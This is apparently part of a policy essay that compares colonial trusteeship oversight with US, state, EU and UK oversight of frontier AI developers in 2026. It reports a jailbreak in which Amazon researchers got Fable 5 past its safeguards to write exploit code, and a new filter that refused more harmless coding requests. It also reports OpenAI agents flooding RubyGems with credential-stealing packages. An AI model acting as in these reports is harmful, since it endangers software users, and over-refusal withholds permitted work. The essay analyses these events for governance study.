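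New Guinea's independence in 1975 left the Pacific islands as the last trust territory. The Trusteeship Council then voted three to one, over Soviet opposition, to stop reporting to the General Assembly. This removed the territory from the agenda of the one UN body where the colonial powers were heavily outnumbered.

The Soviet Union also had a veto, which made it harder for the United States to leave. Washington negotiated separate agreements with the different island groups that let it keep important military rights, and in 1986 it declared the trusteeship over for most of them without asking the Security Council. The Council approved this only in December 1990, as the Cold War was ending. Palau, the last part of the territory, became independent in 1994.

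### When governing powers complied and when they refused

Whether a governing power defied oversight depended less on the territory's value than on how much of that value it could keep after complying. South West Africa had diamonds, white settlers and a border that South Africa wanted to defend, and the South African government expected to lose all of these if it gave way. Iraq had oil and was an important link in Britain's air routes, yet Britain left early because it could keep what it wanted by treaty. The United States did much the same in the Pacific.

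The need for international standing was enough to make governments submit reports, because reporting required little of them. It explains Japan's reporting after 1935 better than any legal duty does. It may also explain why South Africa answered the League's questions about the Bondelswarts attack in the 1920s, when it was a new member anxious for recognition. After 1948, South Africa's government cared much less about its standing abroad than about keeping power at home. It depended on white voters who wanted apartheid, and the UN was demanding changes that would have ended white rule.

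Friendly governments could protect a governing power from the consequences of refusal. For years South Africa's Western partners criticised it but blocked the measures that would have hurt it most. France and Italy had enough influence to hold out for a more genuine independence for Iraq, but accepted oil interests instead.

Colonial powers usually faced few consequences for leaving supervision. South Africa faced no penalty at first for ending its reports, and Japan kept its islands after leaving the League. Australia, however, paid for the damage on Nauru 25 years after the trusteeship ended, because it had accepted the International Court's jurisdiction in advance and could not withdraw that consent once Nauru had sued.

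## The threat of law behind voluntary AI oversight

Unlike South Africa, which defied the UN for decades, AI developers deal with governments that can pass laws, ban exports and cancel contracts. A developer may cooperate to protect its reputation, or because it fears what a government might do if it refused. Events in the United States in the summer of 2026 help separate these motives, because the government first asked for cooperation and then ordered it.

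### The June order and the ban on two models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic espionage, would decide which models the framework covered, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it sets no penalty for developers that stay out.

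Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different power, export controls, to ban all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They shared the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and was only for a small group of organisations doing defensive security work. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

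According to 9to5Mac, an official told Axios that the administration was alarmed by another company's claim to have bypassed the model's safeguards. That company was Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable to point out flaws in software and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details and that the bypass was narrow. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government did not publish evidence that would settle the matter.

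The government had tried persuasion before it issued the order. Axios reported that officials had tried to stop the release and failed. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Yet the company obeyed the order the same day, while saying publicly that it disagreed. This is the most direct comparison of a request with a legal command in the AI record, because the company, the model and the officials' worry were the same in both cases.

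On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were back the next day. Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also refused harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to important models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that his department could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

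For two and a half weeks, the government controlled whether Anthropic could sell its best model, which is the highest grade of constraint. CAISI had little to do with starting the restriction, since Amazon made the finding and the government's power came from export law. But CAISI's testers helped to end it. Anthropic says they examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

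### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the administration made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" ability, not because it had suddenly become more heavy-handed.

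OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave the model to around 20 companies. It said it was acting at the government's request and thought this was the best route to a wide release within weeks, but did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day.

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, starting before the ban on Anthropic's models. But it had expected a staggered release at most and had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The early previews are consistent with wanting good relations with Washington. The customer limit cost OpenAI sales and came two weeks after the ban, so fear of a similar order probably explains much of why the company accepted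 it.

### A framework nobody outside can read

In July the administration also began choosing which organisations got early access to the most powerful models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report.

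The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but would not reveal what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Most of what the public knows comes from people familiar with a briefing for company executives on 4 August. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that the framework covered only closed American models with the strongest hacking abilities. That would probably include models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not those from Meta or SpaceX. Industry executives said it would be risky to skip the voluntary review, especially if safety concerns arose later. Their remark is better evidence of the companies' motives than the companies' public statements about partnership.

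Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued for it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the nonprofit's case. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, which came to 60 pages and included a seven-page framework dated 31 July (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026). The tests may need to be secret, since they would show attackers what the government can detect, but the reason for withholding the rules for taking part is less clear. Without those rules, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has followed the framework.

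Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that all this amounts to licensing. He made the case in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in the law publication Lawfare in October, and at greater length in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In his view, the government now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who can use it early and when the public gets it, although Congress never granted that power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June.

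The administration can point to the order's text, which disclaims licensing. Just Security had argued, four days before the ban, that courts would quickly stop any permit scheme that had no basis in statute. But export law gave officials a statute to rely on, and Anthropic complied and negotiated, so no judge decided whether the law extends that far. Conner is right about the effect on two or three companies, but "licensing" makes the arrangement sound fairer than it is, because an applicant for a licence can normally read the conditions and appeal against a refusal.

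### Duties under state and European law

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have turned things that some developers already did voluntarily into legal duties.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Anyone selling general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most powerful |
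| What they must disclose | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework | A public summary of training data; test results and risk assessments to the AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

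New York has already opened registration for the companies its law will cover, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will be the first state law to require large developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). METR currently reviews Anthropic's reports because Anthropic invites it to. Under the Illinois law, a large developer could not go without an outside check, though much will depend on who picks the auditor.

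SB 53 also lets California's attorney general fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. Because the company writes the framework, its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague promises. In early 2026, soon after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop development unilaterally. There is no evidence that the law was the reason, and Anthropic gave others, but any company revising its framework that year had to think about the fines.

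California does not appear to have fined anyone yet. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law, and no public penalty followed.

The law's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, points out in a set of proposed amendments that the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face may therefore not have been reportable. California's governor has since asked officials to propose a wider definition. The public sees only a yearly summary of the reports.

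The European Commission has much stronger powers. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It could not use these powers or impose fines until August 2026, and no fines are publicly known.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* gives early evidence of how well the reporting duty works. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach but did not report an incident that May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' passwords. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property, which lawyers usually take to mean physical property. The Commission interprets the definition to include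 serious cybersecurity breaches, but its interpretation does not bind the courts, so OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report either incident. OpenAI had also made the Hugging Face breach public, so it would have gained very little by keeping the breach from the regulator.

The Trump administration issued an executive order to override state AI laws it considers burdensome, and California's were a likely target, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but the threat of a lawsuit or of losing federal money may make other states more cautious.

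### Britain's preference for an international agreement

Britain has no comparable law. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the speech, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he promised that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

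Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he indicated these principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. The AI Security Institute will therefore still depend on the goodwill of developers and, as its loss of access in September showed, of the US government. A compact could help if the United States signed it, but the speech proposed no way to enforce one.

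### Developers with less to fear from governments

If reputation were enough, developers should behave much the same whether or not a government can punish them. The legal threat receded in January 2025, when President Trump cancelled President Biden's October 2023 order on his first day in office. The order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with both institutes that year, and gave them very deep access over the summer. This kind of cooperation evidently didn't need a threat, and the companies got free security advice from it.

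Promises that demanded more of companies fared worse in the same months. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor did, and Anthropic narrowed its security standard days before the standard first applied. Competition was also increasing, which might explain all three decisions without any change in the law. Still, one would expect this pattern if reputation protects the cooperation that companies find useful and does little to protect the rest.

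A second check is to look at companies outside the voluntary agreements. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice and does not appear in either institute's testing announcements, but it has published a safety framework and answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. Concern about its reputation or coming laws led Meta to provide documents but not, as far as is known, to give government testers early access.

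xAI did the reverse. It signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May 2026 and stopped answering the survey the same year. Its parent company, SpaceX, depends heavily on government contracts, and a nonprofit's low grade costs it very little.

DeepSeek is largely beyond the reach of American and British regulators, has users around the world, and had no published safety framework in the institute's 2026 index. This is only limited evidence that reputation fails without law, because DeepSeek does answer to the Chinese government, which has different priorities. Its low prices and downloadable models may also attract customers who do not ask about safety policies.

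The French company Mistral received the lowest score in the 2026 index, even though it had been under the EU's duties for almost a year. The Commission could not yet fine anyone, but Mistral may still have been complying fully, because much of what the Act requires goes to regulators in private. A company that does not care about its public image may publish only what the law requires.

The most expensive concessions of 2026 mostly followed government pressure. The main exception is OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company attributed to its own standards. By then, however, every large American developer had seen what happened to Fable.

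### The costs of a strong backstop

Anthropic argued that if officials recalled every model with a narrow bypass, no developer could release anything. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system". By the end of June, some people in the industry missed Biden-style regulation, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Developers can prepare for a strict rule, but they can do little about an unpredictable one except stay on good terms with officials.

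A harsh response can also make people less candid. After Amazon's researchers reported a fairly small flaw, hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product. The next researcher who finds a flaw may hesitate to report it, and a developer may prefer not to look for one. In the short run the ban had the opposite effect, since Anthropic promised the government more information than before. But it made that promise while its best model was off the market, so the promise is weak evidence of how frank its engineers will be in future. LawAI suggests following aviation's practice of giving people who report a mishap some protection from punishment.

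The more serious danger is that a government will use its power for purposes unrelated to safety. The free-market James Madison Institute warns that anyone who can hold up a release can extract concessions in return for allowing it. Conner gives the example of an administration that secretly lets its own party's national committee use a new model before an election while keeping it from the other party.

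The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that this worry is plausible. In early 2026 the Department of Defense wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic would not permit Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on social media that he intended to remove the company from the federal supply chain, and he did so formally on 3 March. The department had 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products, and its contractors could not use Claude in their work for the department.

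Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon was free to stop buying from it and offered to help it switch suppliers. But it objected to being labelled a "supply chain risk", a term it associated with malicious actors. The government had applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

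That law covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority took "manipulate" in its dictionary sense of skilfully controlling something, so it did not need to find bad intent. It said it had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, wrote that the ruling extended the law to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". LawAI's analysis of the case agrees with her. It traces the wording to congressional hearings about Russian and Chinese companies suspected of helping spies, and argues that on the majority's reading almost any deliberate design choice could make a company a risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

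The dispute was about military use rather than testing, but it affects oversight in two ways. The government punished Anthropic for stating its limits openly, writing them into contracts and sticking to them, which is how safety advocates want developers to treat their commitments. The feud also made the June export ban harder to interpret. Even Conner accepts that the ban may have been legitimate, and the similar request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. But a court has found that the government retaliated against Anthropic, so officials will struggle to convince people that their next order against the company is about security.

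Some reformers also want to use government purchasing to promote safety. Liu describes how NIST's voluntary 2014 cybersecurity framework became compulsory for federal agencies in 2017, then spread to private companies through their contracts with those agencies. Several states later gave companies that followed such standards a defence against lawsuits over data breaches. A 2012 consumer privacy code had no such support from government spending, and the bill to make it binding never found a sponsor. Liu thinks AI testing could follow the cybersecurity example. That is possible, but the Pentagon used the same buying power to push a developer into dropping a safety limit.

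These objections are stronger against unwritten power than against a reserve power set out in law. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions if officials disclose them, courts can review them and Congress can overturn them. Under such a law, an institute like CAISI could keep its advisory role and supply the technical evidence, and a judge could ask to see that evidence before a company had to withdraw its product.
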